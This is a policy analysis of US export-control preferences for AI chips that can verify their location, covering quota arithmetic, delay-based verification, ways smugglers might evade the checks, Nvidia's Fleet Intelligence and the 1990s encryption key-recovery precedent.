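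A licensing preference can take the form of lighter conditions after approval. BIS can attach conditions to a license, as it did when it approved sales to G42 and Humain subject to security and reporting requirements. If the chips could report their own location, BIS could ask for fewer inventory reports or site visits. Signed replies from the chips might even be better evidence than a visit. In the Super Micro case, replica servers allegedly looked convincing to inspectors, but a replica has no working chip and therefore no secret key to sign a reply.

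A licensing preference might do little to reduce a data center operator's paperwork, because new reports on governed chips could replace the ones it no longer had to file. Under Burga's proposal, exporters would have to report regularly on whether certified chips still met the security terms and tell BIS immediately if they learned of tampering.

### Loosening and tightening

BIS can create the same gap between governed and ungoverned chips by loosening the rules for governed chips or tightening them for ungoverned ones. In October 2026, a Malaysian company needed no license for either kind. Requiring licenses only for ungoverned chips at that point would have been a tightening. BIS instead required licenses for both in November, so exempting governed chips now would be a loosening. Either route would leave the Malaysian company under the same rules.

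The difference matters if the technology fails, for example because smugglers find a cheap way to fake a chip's location. If BIS had loosened its rules for governed chips, those chips would be exported with less scrutiny than before the preference, based on worthless evidence. If BIS had tightened its rules for ungoverned chips only, governed chips would be exported under the terms that applied to all chips before. Burga prefers tightening for this reason. He adds that if no manufacturer gets its chips certified, the only effect of tightening is that fewer chips can reach less trusted countries without a license.

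Tightening would also burden honest buyers. A Malaysian hospital group that had done nothing wrong would face a new license requirement because the manufacturer of the chips it wanted had chosen not to offer location verification. Burga argues that broad export restrictions weaken American companies and encourage customers to look for foreign suppliers. His case for tightening is therefore strongest where manufacturers can add the function quickly. He believes they can do so for delay-based verification, which uses capabilities that advanced chips already have. A legal duty to verify, like the one in the Chip Security Act, would go further by removing the option of exporting chips without verification.

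The exemption that BIS raised in October 2023 would have loosened existing controls, and the January 2026 rule did loosen them for China. The national authorization instead offered relief from a worldwide license requirement that BIS was introducing at the same time. It is the only one of these instruments that mentions location checks.

Since November 2026, the way to create a preference has depended on whether buyers in a country need a license. Where they do, as in Malaysia and the Gulf, BIS can loosen the requirements for governed chips. Where ordinary buyers do not, as in Germany and Japan, a preference would require a new restriction on ungoverned chips. The Secretary of Commerce could also combine the two approaches when adding a country to the list of those where buyers need a license. If India were added, for example, the requirement could cover only ungoverned chips, and Indian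 buyers could still buy governed chips without a license.

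## A proposed license-free quota for certified chips

Tao Burga's 2025 proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, is the most fully drafted licensing preference for AI chips and includes rule text for BIS to adopt. It would have let each company in certain riskier countries import about 200 H100s a year without a license, or 1,700 if the chips had a security certificate. It was based on an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since repealed, and the same quota would have a very different effect today.

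### The exception for small orders

The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders called Low Processing Performance (LPP). Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the yearly quota of 26,900,000 TPP covered a buyer's purchases from all its suppliers. BIS counted the ultimate parent company as the buyer, so a group with ten subsidiaries still had one quota. Companies located or headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau could not use the exception. A notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), adds that the exception did not cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country.

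The buyer had to sign a statement that it had not used up its quota, and the exporter had to email a copy to BIS within 30 days of shipping. Exporters had to notify BIS in advance only when a shipment reached 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s. A buyer could therefore use its whole quota in nine smaller shipments without BIS getting advance notice.

Burga expected LPP to become the weakest part of the chip controls. His amendment would have cut the quota to 3,200,000 TPP for ordinary chips and kept it at 26,900,000 for certified ones. The cut would have applied to buyers located or headquartered in Country Groups D:1 or D:4, or in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore or Thailand. Burga named those six countries because modeling suggested they might be diversion hotspots, and he expected BIS to revise the list once certified chips began to show where diversion was happening.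 The five countries that BIS added in November 2026 were Brazil and four of Burga's six (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand).

According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS removed the United Arab Emirates from D:4 effective 10 July 2026 and named Emirati parties that can receive certain advanced chips without a license. This corrects the earlier account of the November rule, which listed the Emirates in D:4 and every buyer there as needing a license. The rules for buyers that BIS did not name are less clear.

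### What the certificate would require

Burga called the certificate "High Security" certification. The chip's maker would apply once for each model. BIS would decide with other agencies and could move faster on a new model that used a security mechanism it had already approved.

The draft rule describes two kinds of security feature. One lets the exporter and BIS check regularly, for example monthly, that a chip has not moved to a forbidden destination. Burga wanted these checks to focus on avoiding false negatives, in which a smuggled chip appears to be where it should be. Makers could apply on this basis starting 60 days after BIS published the rule. The other kind makes the chip much less useful for prohibited work, especially training AI models with military uses, by slowing it down or cutting its connections to other chips. The draft introduces these features after ten months because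 they need more development.

The draft joins location verification and throttling with "AND/OR", so it is unclear whether a chip needs both. If one is enough, a manufacturer could get and keep its certificate with location verification alone. If both are required after the tenth month, a chip certified on day 60 would need a throttling function by the end of the year or lose its status. A manufacturer would want to know which rule applies before committing to a design, since throttling takes much more engineering work.

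Either way, the feature would also have to resist tampering or show signs of it. Burga wanted the money or work needed to defeat it to grow with the number of chips, so that a smuggler might have to spend days in a laboratory on each chip and could not spend a million dollars once on a method that then worked on every chip for free.

The maker would have to prove that its mechanism meets the requirements. Burga suggests that the maker could pay independent evaluators, invite outsiders to attack the chip for a reward, or release the mechanism gradually and watch how it performs. BIS could later revoke the certificate if the mechanism no longer met the requirements.

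Exporters have a duty to report tampering, but one that reports a serious flaw may lose its certificate. The duty also begins only when the exporter has knowledge of the problem, so exporters have little reason to look for flaws. BIS would probably need its own source of information, such as researchers who buy certified chips and try to break them.

### What a certificate would be worth

An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the full quota comes to about 1,700 chips and the reduced one to about 200. Burga values 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. A certificate would therefore let each buyer get about 1,500 more chips a year, worth about $37.5 million, without a license.

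The Malaysian company that wants 1,024 H100s in 128 servers could import all of them without a license if the chips were certified, using about 60% of its quota. If the chips weren't certified, it could import only 25 servers without a license and would need one for the other 103.

The quota covers fewer chips as chip performance improves. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 36,000.

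| Chip | TPP per chip | Quota without certificate | Quota with certificate | Extra chips | Value of the extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 202 | 1,699 | 1,497 | $37.4 million at $25,000 each |
| B200 | 36,000 | 88 | 747 | 659 | $26.4 million at $40,000 each |

The $40,000 price for the B200 is an assumption, but a certificate would be worth less for the B200 than for the H100 at any price below about $57,000. If the Malaysian company ordered B200s, the full quota would cover only 93 of its 128 servers. Designing a security feature into a new chip can take years, and a fixed quota might be worth considerably less by the time the chip went on sale. BIS could avoid this by raising the quota as chips get faster, but that would allow more computing power to be exported without a license.

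These amounts are also sales revenue, and many of the sales would happen anyway. If BIS would have licensed the other 103 servers after a few weeks, the certificate spares the seller only the wait and the risk of refusal, and the seller gains much less than $37.5 million. Gayed puts Nvidia's fiscal 2026 revenue at $215.94 billion. To add 1% to that, about 58 buyers would each have to use the whole extra allowance on sales that Nvidia would otherwise lose.

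### If the verification fails

Burga argues that his proposal carries little risk even if smugglers learn to defeat the certified chips, because it only tightens the rules for uncertified ones. (He writes that restrictions would then be "no higher" than before, but his argument only works if they are "no lower".) Whether he is right depends on the rules that applied before the preference, which have changed twice since he wrote. The table shows how many H100s a Malaysian-owned company could import each year without a license.

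| Rules | Uncertified chips | Certified chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule as written | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| The same rule with Burga's amendment | 200 | 1,700 |
| Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | No limit | No limit |
| Since 19 November 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Current rules with a certified quota added | 0 | 1,700 |

If the baseline is the AI Diffusion Rule as written, Burga is right about the quota, because a worthless certificate would leave the Malaysian company with the same 1,700 chips as before.

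Scrutiny could still fall, however. Burga sees it as an advantage of location checks that BIS could focus on chips that stop reporting while "not worrying about chips that continue to provide consistent location data". That is a sensible use of a small staff if the data are reliable. But if smugglers could fake the data, BIS would pay the least attention to the chips they had diverted.

His baseline was also fairly loose for some countries. The D:1 and D:4 countries had been under chip controls since October 2023, but LPP gave buyers there a license-free quota unless their country was also in D:5. So for a Vietnamese company, controls "no looser" than LPP would keep a relaxation that was only a few months old.

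The proposal no longer had a purpose in Malaysia after BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, because Malaysian-owned companies then needed no quota, with or without a certificate.

BIS then removed LPP in November 2026. Only Gayed names it among the deletions, but Morrison Foerster also reports that the November rule removes "a number of license exceptions", and LPP came from the regulations that BIS says it rescinded. The exception is almost certainly gone, and Burga's draft now amends a section that no longer exists.

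BIS could write a new exception with the same numbers, but it would now loosen controls in Malaysia by raising each buyer's license-free quota from zero to 1,700 H100s a year. If a certificate failed, Malaysia would be less protected than it is today. Revocation would stop further shipments, but Burga's draft has no provision for recovering chips that have already arrived.

Unlike an unlimited exception for certified chips, the annual limit would at least contain the damage. BIS could start with a smaller quota and raise it as evidence about the chips accumulated. Burga says the certified limit could be higher or lower than 1,700. The original reasoning also still applies in India and the Philippines, where a 3,200,000 TPP limit on uncertified chips would be a new restriction.

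### Shell companies

Smugglers could get around a per-buyer quota by setting up shell companies to claim additional quotas. Burga notes that they can set one up online in hours or days for as little as a few thousand dollars. LPP's rule that related companies share one quota would stop an honest corporate group from claiming several, but not a smuggler who registers each company under a different person's name.

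Suppose smugglers want 50,000 H100s. With a quota of 1,700 they need 30 shell companies, and with a quota of 200 they need 250. If each company costs $5,000 to set up, the lower quota raises the setup cost from $150,000 to $1.25 million. The chips cost $1.25 billion at Burga's price, so the increase is less than 0.1% of the chip cost.

Burga's claim that the lower quota would make large-scale smuggling much harder must therefore depend on the difficulty of running so many companies and the attention they would attract. The claim has some merit. Each company would need a signatory, a plausible address and a supplier willing to sell to it, and LPP's ban on sales through distributors would have excluded the middlemen who usually ask the fewest questions. BIS would also have received 250 buyer statements instead of 30. But BIS staff would have had to compare the statements and notice the pattern,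 and the statements would have arrived up to a month after the chips shipped.

With certified chips available, smugglers could use either many companies to buy ordinary chips or a few to buy chips that report their location. If they moved certified chips to China, a monthly check should reveal within weeks that the chips had stopped responding or were responding from too far away. BIS could then investigate the seller and bar it from using the exception again. It probably couldn't recover the chips, and the shell company that bought them would have nothing left to seize. Only a throttling feature would make the smuggled chips less useful, which is a good reason to read the draft's "AND/OR" as "and".

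A quota of 26,900,000 TPP is also more than twice the November rule's remote-access threshold. A single shell company could therefore break that rule by renting all its certified chips to a Chinese customer, yet still pass every location check.

### Who would test the chips

Burga describes BIS as "chronically underfunded and understaffed" and doubts that it could evaluate the chips by itself. He wants the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to help. Chipmakers would fund most of the testing, and BIS would judge their evidence.

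Certifying chip models instead of shipments would keep the number of applications small, since Nvidia and its competitors release only a few data-center chips a year. But each application would be difficult to judge, and a mistake would affect every chip of that model. Officials would have to decide whether a company's own tests were rigorous enough, and few people outside the chip companies know the hardware well. The laboratories that BIS requires for H200 sales to China could help, but showing that nobody can extract a secret key is much harder than measuring a chip's performance.

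BIS would have very little time to prepare. Burga's draft leaves the detailed standard for location checks blank, and BIS would have to fill it in before publishing the rule. It would then have sixty days to design an application form and agree with the other agencies on how to judge the results.

Chips would still need monitoring after certification. If 100 buyers each imported 1,500 certified chips, 150,000 chips would have to report every month. If 1% missed a report, 1,500 chips would need investigating, though most would probably be broken or switched off for repairs. Burga's draft requires that both the exporter and BIS be able to check a chip's location, but it makes neither responsible for finding out why a chip has stopped reporting.

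## What a chip must prove to qualify

Burga's draft leaves BIS to decide how chips should prove their location. Delay-based verification could provide most of that proof, because it can show that a chip is too close to a known server to be in China. But it cannot show who is using the chip, and it provides no information until someone plugs the chip in.

### From a timed message to a distance

One check takes five steps:

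1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops its clock and checks the signature. Since the number was new, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.
5. The server records the chip's identity, the date, the delay and the result.

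The conversion depends on the speed of light. In glass fiber, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, but the signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds (ms), it is at most 1,000 km away. It cannot be in mainland China, because the nearest point there is about 2,200 km from Singapore and a reply would take at least 22 ms.

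Radio links are faster than glass fiber because their signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 km of distance per millisecond of round-trip time, a limit that no technology can beat. The 10 ms reply then puts the chip within 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China. The choice of limit matters more for slower replies.

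| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance in fiber | Maximum distance at light speed | Could the chip be in mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 18 ms | 1,800 km | 2,700 km | Only with a link faster than fiber |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum because cables bend, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 2 ms, a chip next door to the server could appear to be 200 km away. But these delays only make a chip look farther away, so they can't make one in Shanghai look close to Singapore. The server can also repeat the challenge and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to prove the chip is nearby.

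Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early design study published by the think tank IAPS (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), puts the method's precision at anywhere from 10 to 1,000 km. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best case at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Even that is too coarse to tell a data center in Johor from one across the strait in Singapore.

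Timing alone could be enough for a licensing preference that required only that chips stay out of arms-embargoed countries. If the preference also required chips to stay in the destination country, as the national authorization of January 2025 did, timing alone could not show whether a chip exported to Johor was still in Malaysia. Brass and Aarne recommend adding the narrower anti-smuggling check to chips as soon as possible, but they see unresolved problems with locating a chip anywhere in the world.

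Even the narrower check is difficult near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a chip there has less than 1.5 ms to spare for signing, routing and bends in the cable, wherever the server is. Avellar and Grunewald suggest dense networks of landmark servers around high-risk countries. More servers would shorten the cable routes, but the chip would still have to sign very quickly.

### How the alternatives compare

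CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five ways of locating a chip: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, methods that infer location from nearby networks, and delay-based verification. Feldgoise told Tavenner that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

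Location verification needs more than accuracy. GPS can locate a device to within about 3 meters, but IAPS notes that someone can fake its signals for around $200. The signals may also fail to reach a chip inside a data center.

CSET's verdict on mail-in inspections is hard to reconcile with that of Avellar and Grunewald, who rate a very similar method, random return requests, as highly effective. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. But as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, a smuggler could move a serial-number label to another chip or send in a replica. If the chip supports attestation, embassy staff could remove much of this risk by powering it up and having it sign a challenge.

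CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than server-based checks in any scenario. Inspections are at a disadvantage because an inspector has to travel to every site, while one server can check thousands of chips.

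The result is less certain than the 10 million scenarios make it look. The ranking is probably right, since it held across the input ranges that the researchers chose. But the detection figures are still forecasts, because the scenarios don't measure what share of diverted chips the method would catch in practice. Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those that nobody yet uses for export control verification.

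CSET's *Export controls* page recommends combining delay-based verification with a small number of physical inspections. A server can report that 200 chips have stopped responding, but someone has to visit the building to find out whether the racks are empty.

### What the checks would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the built-in software that would let a chip answer challenges, would cost less than $1 million to develop. They estimate that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They cite Brass and Aarne's study for both figures.

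In the summary of that study, Brass and Aarne give a lower total, writing that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million "to set up and maintain for several years". That figure covers the whole system. In the 2026 paper, $1 million covers only the firmware, and the servers cost more than that in their first year. The difference might be because the 2026 paper assumes a larger server network. Both papers come from the same institute, so their figures are not independent estimates and are best read as a rough idea of the scale.

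Spread over 100,000 chips, the cost of the server network would be $25 to $125 per chip each year, or at most 0.5% of the $25,000 price of an H100.

Burga's quota might produce 1,500 missed reports a month. Investigating them would add full-time work for about nine people at an hour per report, and a case that requires a trip to Malaysia would take far longer. The cost of the technology is unlikely to stop a manufacturer from seeking a preference, but BIS might struggle to staff the investigations.

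### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, optional software announced in December 2025 for monitoring chips across data centers, already does part of this. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia confirmed the tool could indicate which country chips were in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia's location feature uses communication delays with servers the company runs.

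The software is free and open source. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, it shows a customer all its GPUs worldwide, monitors their health, and cryptographically checks their integrity.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that rent out GPUs. By then, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused.

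The requirement is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, and BIS has not offered easier licensing in return. At least one seller would welcome that trade, and he works in the market where a preference would matter most. Richard Rudometkin is head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that his customers there had passed screening but now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". If promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help get them approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it".

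Fleet Intelligence has three gaps as a test for a licensing preference. The first is that it does not cover all buyers. For example, Nvidia's requirement would not apply to a Malaysian bank that bought chips for its own use, because the bank would not be a neocloud.

Older chips may also be left out. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports the necessary attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. If so, the 1,024 H100s in the Malaysian company's order would not qualify. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype of delay-based verification on H100s, so the hardware may not be the obstacle.

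The most serious gap is that the customer controls the evidence. Nvidia describes a tool that lets customers verify their products' identity and location "for BIS audits", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, also writes that the records are used in those audits. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive data at other times. If it doesn't, a company could sell its chips, stop running the software and go unnoticed until the next audit. A preference would need someone other than the buyer to notice when the data stops arriving.

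### Reports on how chips are used

Location reveals little about who benefits from a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which would pass the same location check whether it served an American company's cloud customers or sat in a cluster that a middleman linked to China used for training.

Usage reporting could help tell these cases apart. A chip could keep a signed count of the hours it ran or the calculations it performed, and of the other chips it worked with. An official could then see whether a thousand chips had spent three months on one large job, which would suggest that someone was training a model.

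A chip cannot identify the customer paying for it, however. That information is in the cloud company's contracts and billing system, and even those might list a Chinese company renting through a Singaporean subsidiary as Singaporean. The November rule also bases its threshold on the computing power a data center provides to Chinese companies, regardless of how much they use, so BIS could not check compliance by counting calculations. It would need a list showing which chips the operator had assigned to each customer and where each customer's parent company was located.

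Avellar and Grunewald's closest equivalent is an audit of how much computing power a cloud provider has allotted to each customer. They rate it as moderately effective and relatively invasive. The audit would rely on the provider's records, but signed reports from the chips could make those records harder to falsify. For example, if a provider claimed that 500 chips had been idle, the chips' counters could show that they had been running all month.

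Nobody has turned usage verification into a standard that a manufacturer could build to. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* mentions "metering to detect policy violations without revealing sensitive data" as one possible feature but does not specify what the chip would measure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering, privacy for chip owners, and compatibility with different cluster designs among the problems still to solve, and says cost and lead time also need study. BIS could base a preference on location fairly soon, but for usage it would have to rely on the operator's own declarations and audits for now.

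### Ways around a location check

A shell company that imports chips into Malaysia and sends them straight on to China exploits the period before installation. Nobody switches the chips on in Malaysia, so they have no record there that could change. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip can't respond to a landmark server while it is in transit or in a warehouse. The only warning BIS would get is that the chips never sent a first report.

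A more sophisticated smuggler could extract the secret key from a chip and load it onto a small computer in Singapore, which would answer every challenge promptly while the chip worked in Shanghai. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. They would still have to show that the method works on 100,000 chips of the same model.

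A smuggler who gained control of a landmark server could falsify the delays directly. Checking chips against several servers with different operators would make this harder.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn that someone could use dark fiber, which is spare cable, as a fast private line to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This should fool only a verifier that bases its distance estimates on ordinary internet traffic. If such a verifier counted 50 km for each millisecond of round trip, it would place a chip that replied in 25 ms about 1,250 km from Singapore, but a private line could carry that reply from southern China. A verifier that used the physical limits in the table above would avoid this error, because light travels no faster in dark fiber than in other glass fiber.

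### A possible qualification rule

No government has yet adopted detailed terms for such a test. The terms below would suit the Malaysian company's order, though BIS would need to run trials to set the numbers.

| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| When must a chip first report? | Within 60 days of export |
| How often after that? | At least one sufficiently fast reply every week |
| What must the reply prove? | That the chip is outside every arms-embargoed country, at 150 km per millisecond |
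| What if the site loses its connection? | The operator reports the outage and has 14 days to restore service |
| What if a chip stays silent? | It counts as missing until it replies or the owner produces it |
| Who holds the records? | The server operator, with a copy for an independent auditor |
| What ends eligibility? | Too many missing chips, a false record or proof of diversion |

The first deadline matters most because smugglers divert chips before they are installed. A long deadline would give a shell company more time to disappear, but a short one would hurt honest buyers, since a data center may have to store servers while it waits for electricity. With a 60-day deadline, BIS would learn about a diverted shipment two months after export, which is late but much sooner than it might from an occasional inspection. BIS could grant extensions to buyers who let an inspector see the crates.

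Burga suggested monthly checks. Weekly checks would expose a missing chip sooner and add little network traffic, because each message is tiny. The server could send challenges at random times during the week and require only one good reply, so that brief network faults would not count against the owner.

Silent chips need a stricter rule than brief faults do. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs a year. At that rate, the Malaysian company would lose about five of its 1,024 chips a year. If BIS allowed 1% of chips to go silent each month, the company could sell ten a month, or 120 a year, without breaking the rule. BIS could prevent this by keeping a running total of silent chips instead of restarting the count each month.

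BIS could check whether chips that have stopped responding are really broken by asking operators to return a random sample. Suppose an operator says that 100 chips have failed but has sold half of them. If BIS asks for five, it has a 97% chance of requesting at least one that the operator cannot produce. If the operator has sold only ten, BIS would need to request about 20 to have a 90% chance. A broken chip can't sign a challenge to prove its identity, so inspectors would have to examine it for signs of relabeling.

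All the chips in a data center can also stop responding at once, either because the connection has failed or because someone has moved the servers. When the chips respond again, the verifier can compare their new delays with the old ones. Brass and Aarne suggest treating a sudden change as a reason to investigate, since a change in the network could also cause it.

It is less obvious who should keep the records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip manufacturers run the landmark servers, which is practical because they already manage the keys. But Nvidia would be judging its own customers, and it could lose sales if a check failed. An independent auditor with a copy of the records would reduce that conflict of interest, although BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors yet.

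The records themselves could be short. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends location verification, says that the checks would not reveal what models a chip was training or what data it was processing. It adds that chip operators already track each GPU's power consumption and temperature. That is a fair answer to the fear that location checks would expose customers' work, but a full list of a company's chips and their locations would still be valuable to its competitors. BIS could limit the risk by receiving only the failures and requesting other records when it had a reason to. (Critics of mandatory verification also worry that attackers could exploit the function itself.)

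The penalty should depend on what the evidence proves. A slow reply to a server in Singapore shows only that a chip might be in China, so BIS could open an investigation. A 3 ms reply to a server in Hong Kong would be much stronger evidence, because it would put the chip within 450 km of Hong Kong, far from Malaysia, and BIS could suspend the buyer immediately. If someone found a cheap way to extract keys, BIS would have to withdraw the certificate for the whole chip model.

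Suspension would do little to deter a shell company that planned only one purchase. BIS could make the exemption depend on continued reporting, so that an operator would need a license to keep using chips that had stopped reporting. The November rule already works in a similar way when a data center starts renting to Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. BIS could also bar an exporter from using the preference if several of its buyers failed to meet the reporting condition. That would give the exporter, which would still be in business after the shell company disappeared, a reason to vet its buyers before shipping.

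## Earlier export preferences for encryption products

The US government offered encryption companies a similar bargain in the 1990s. From December 1996, companies could export stronger encryption without a license if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's keys. Dozens of companies made the promise, but few submitted a product that had the feature. Two years later, the government extended the license exemption to companies that had not made the promise.

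### The offer of December 1996

Encryption scrambles data using a secret number called a key. Someone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit of key length doubles the number to try. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would need 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and more than two years to try every 56-bit key. The Clinton administration feared that criminals and foreign governments would use keys too long to guess. Under key recovery, a trusted organization would keep a spare key, or the means to reconstruct it, and hand it over on a lawful request. (The Clipper Chip of 1993, which opponents of location checks on AI chips still cite, was an earlier version of this idea.)

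In *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA, renamed BIS in 2002) took over control of commercial encryption, which had been on the State Department's arms list. The bureau required a license for every destination except Canada, but offered three easier routes.

| Product | What the exporter had to do | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
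| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Pass a one-time review | 7 working days |
| 56-bit products without key recovery | Pass a one-time review, submit a key recovery plan and renew every six months | 15 days |
| Key recovery products with keys of any length | Pass a one-time review of the product and of whoever would hold the keys | None given |
| Everything else | Apply for a license | About 40 days |

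Permission to export 56-bit products was the inducement for companies to support key recovery. A company's senior management had to send BXA a letter with a plan and milestones for developing, producing or marketing products with key recovery. If BXA approved the plan, the company could use a new license exception, Key Management Infrastructure (KMI), for six months at a time until 31 December 1998. BXA estimated that a plan would take 40 hours to write and each progress report eight hours. A company that joined at the start and renewed three times would have spent about 64 hours on its plan and progress reports for two years of 56-bit exports.

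Products that already had key recovery could use the same exception with no limit on key length. Exporters could send them to China and any other country except Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. But BXA required that the encryption not work until officials were able to recover the keys "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". An agent acceptable to BXA had to release keys within two hours of a lawful request, and its staff needed either a security clearance or both a clean criminal record and a good credit check. Customers who wanted to hold their own keys also needed BXA's approval.

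### Plans filed and products approved

By the end of September 1997, 40 companies had filed plans, according to *Encryption*, a chapter of an official review of export controls. BXA had approved 32 and rejected none. Only eight companies had asked it to review products with key recovery, and it had approved four of those products. By February 1998, BXA had approved 47 plans and was considering five more, according to a speech by Under Secretary William Reinsch reproduced in Young's *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey* (1998).

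The number of plans filed is a poor measure of interest in key recovery. A plan took about a week's work and let a company export 56-bit products immediately, so even a company with little intention of building key recovery had a reason to file one. BXA could refuse to renew the exception if the company missed its milestones, but by then the company would already have been able to export for six months.

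Neither Reinsch's speech nor the official review gives the number of key recovery products that companies later shipped. The number was probably small, since only four were approved in the first nine months.

Foreign buyers could also get encryption without key recovery by waiting for a license. In those nine months, BXA received 1,488 license applications for encryption. It approved 1,075 of them, worth $3.3 billion, rejected 20, worth $1.1 million, and returned 97 without a decision. Some approvals lasted four to ten years, so the approved value overstates annual sales. Exporters also may not have applied for sales they expected BXA to refuse. Still, BXA approved enough ordinary licenses that many buyers could avoid key recovery.

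Companies told BXA in early 1997 that no market existed for key recovery. The Justice Department was more hopeful. In *Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption*, Litt (1997) told Congress that much of the world was moving toward a consensus in favor of it. Key recovery had some commercial use, since a business might want a spare key to its own files in case an employee lost one, and BXA approved four American organizations to hold their own keys. But a foreign company had little reason to want a product whose keys American officials might obtain without its knowledge.

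### How the relaxations removed the inducement

BXA soon began to offer similar benefits without asking for key recovery. In May 1997, the Commerce Department announced that banks could give home-banking software with keys of any length to customers around the world. Its reason was that banks already had to give the authorities information about transactions. In 1998, it also eased the export rules for strong encryption sold to banks in 45 countries.

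The two-year window closed at the end of December 1998. BXA let every company export 56-bit products to most of the world without a plan and ended the progress reviews, although it could have stopped companies that had not delivered from exporting 56-bit products. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, exporters also no longer had to name a key recovery agent for BXA to review. They could send encryption of any strength to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, with or without key recovery.

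By then, 56-bit encryption was also worth less to buyers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine it had built for the purpose.

Key recovery still made it easier to sell products with longer keys to ordinary foreign companies. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) removed most of this advantage in January 2000 by allowing retail products with keys of any length to be exported after a technical review. BIS later deleted the KMI exception, which it said had "become obsolete".

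Suppose one company spent 1997 and 1998 building key recovery, while another filed a plan and made only enough progress to keep its exception. In 1999, both could export 56-bit products on the same terms. In 2000, both could export much stronger retail products, and few of the first company's customers wanted key recovery.

Companies had submitted few key recovery products even before most of the relaxations, so the relaxations cannot be the whole reason the policy failed. But companies could see early on that the controls might loosen. The House bill on which Litt testified in September 1997 would have freed many encryption exports. A later Senate bill would have allowed exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available.

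### Weaker editions for export

American software companies could already sell abroad more simply by weakening the encryption in their export editions. Netscape, for example, offered its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere. The two editions could share almost all their code.

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) made it easy for companies to get approval for software with weak encryption. Its seven-day route accepted only two encryption algorithms, with keys of at most 40 bits, and the software could not let users change them. To check that the software used the algorithm correctly, BXA gave the company a sample text and a key, and the company sent back the encrypted text.

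The administration did not restrict encryption inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explained that the administration was trying to influence domestic products through export controls, since most companies did not want to make two versions. A company that wanted to sell one strong product everywhere would have to include key recovery. But a company that already sold two versions could avoid key recovery by continuing to do so, and a second version costs much less for software than for chips.

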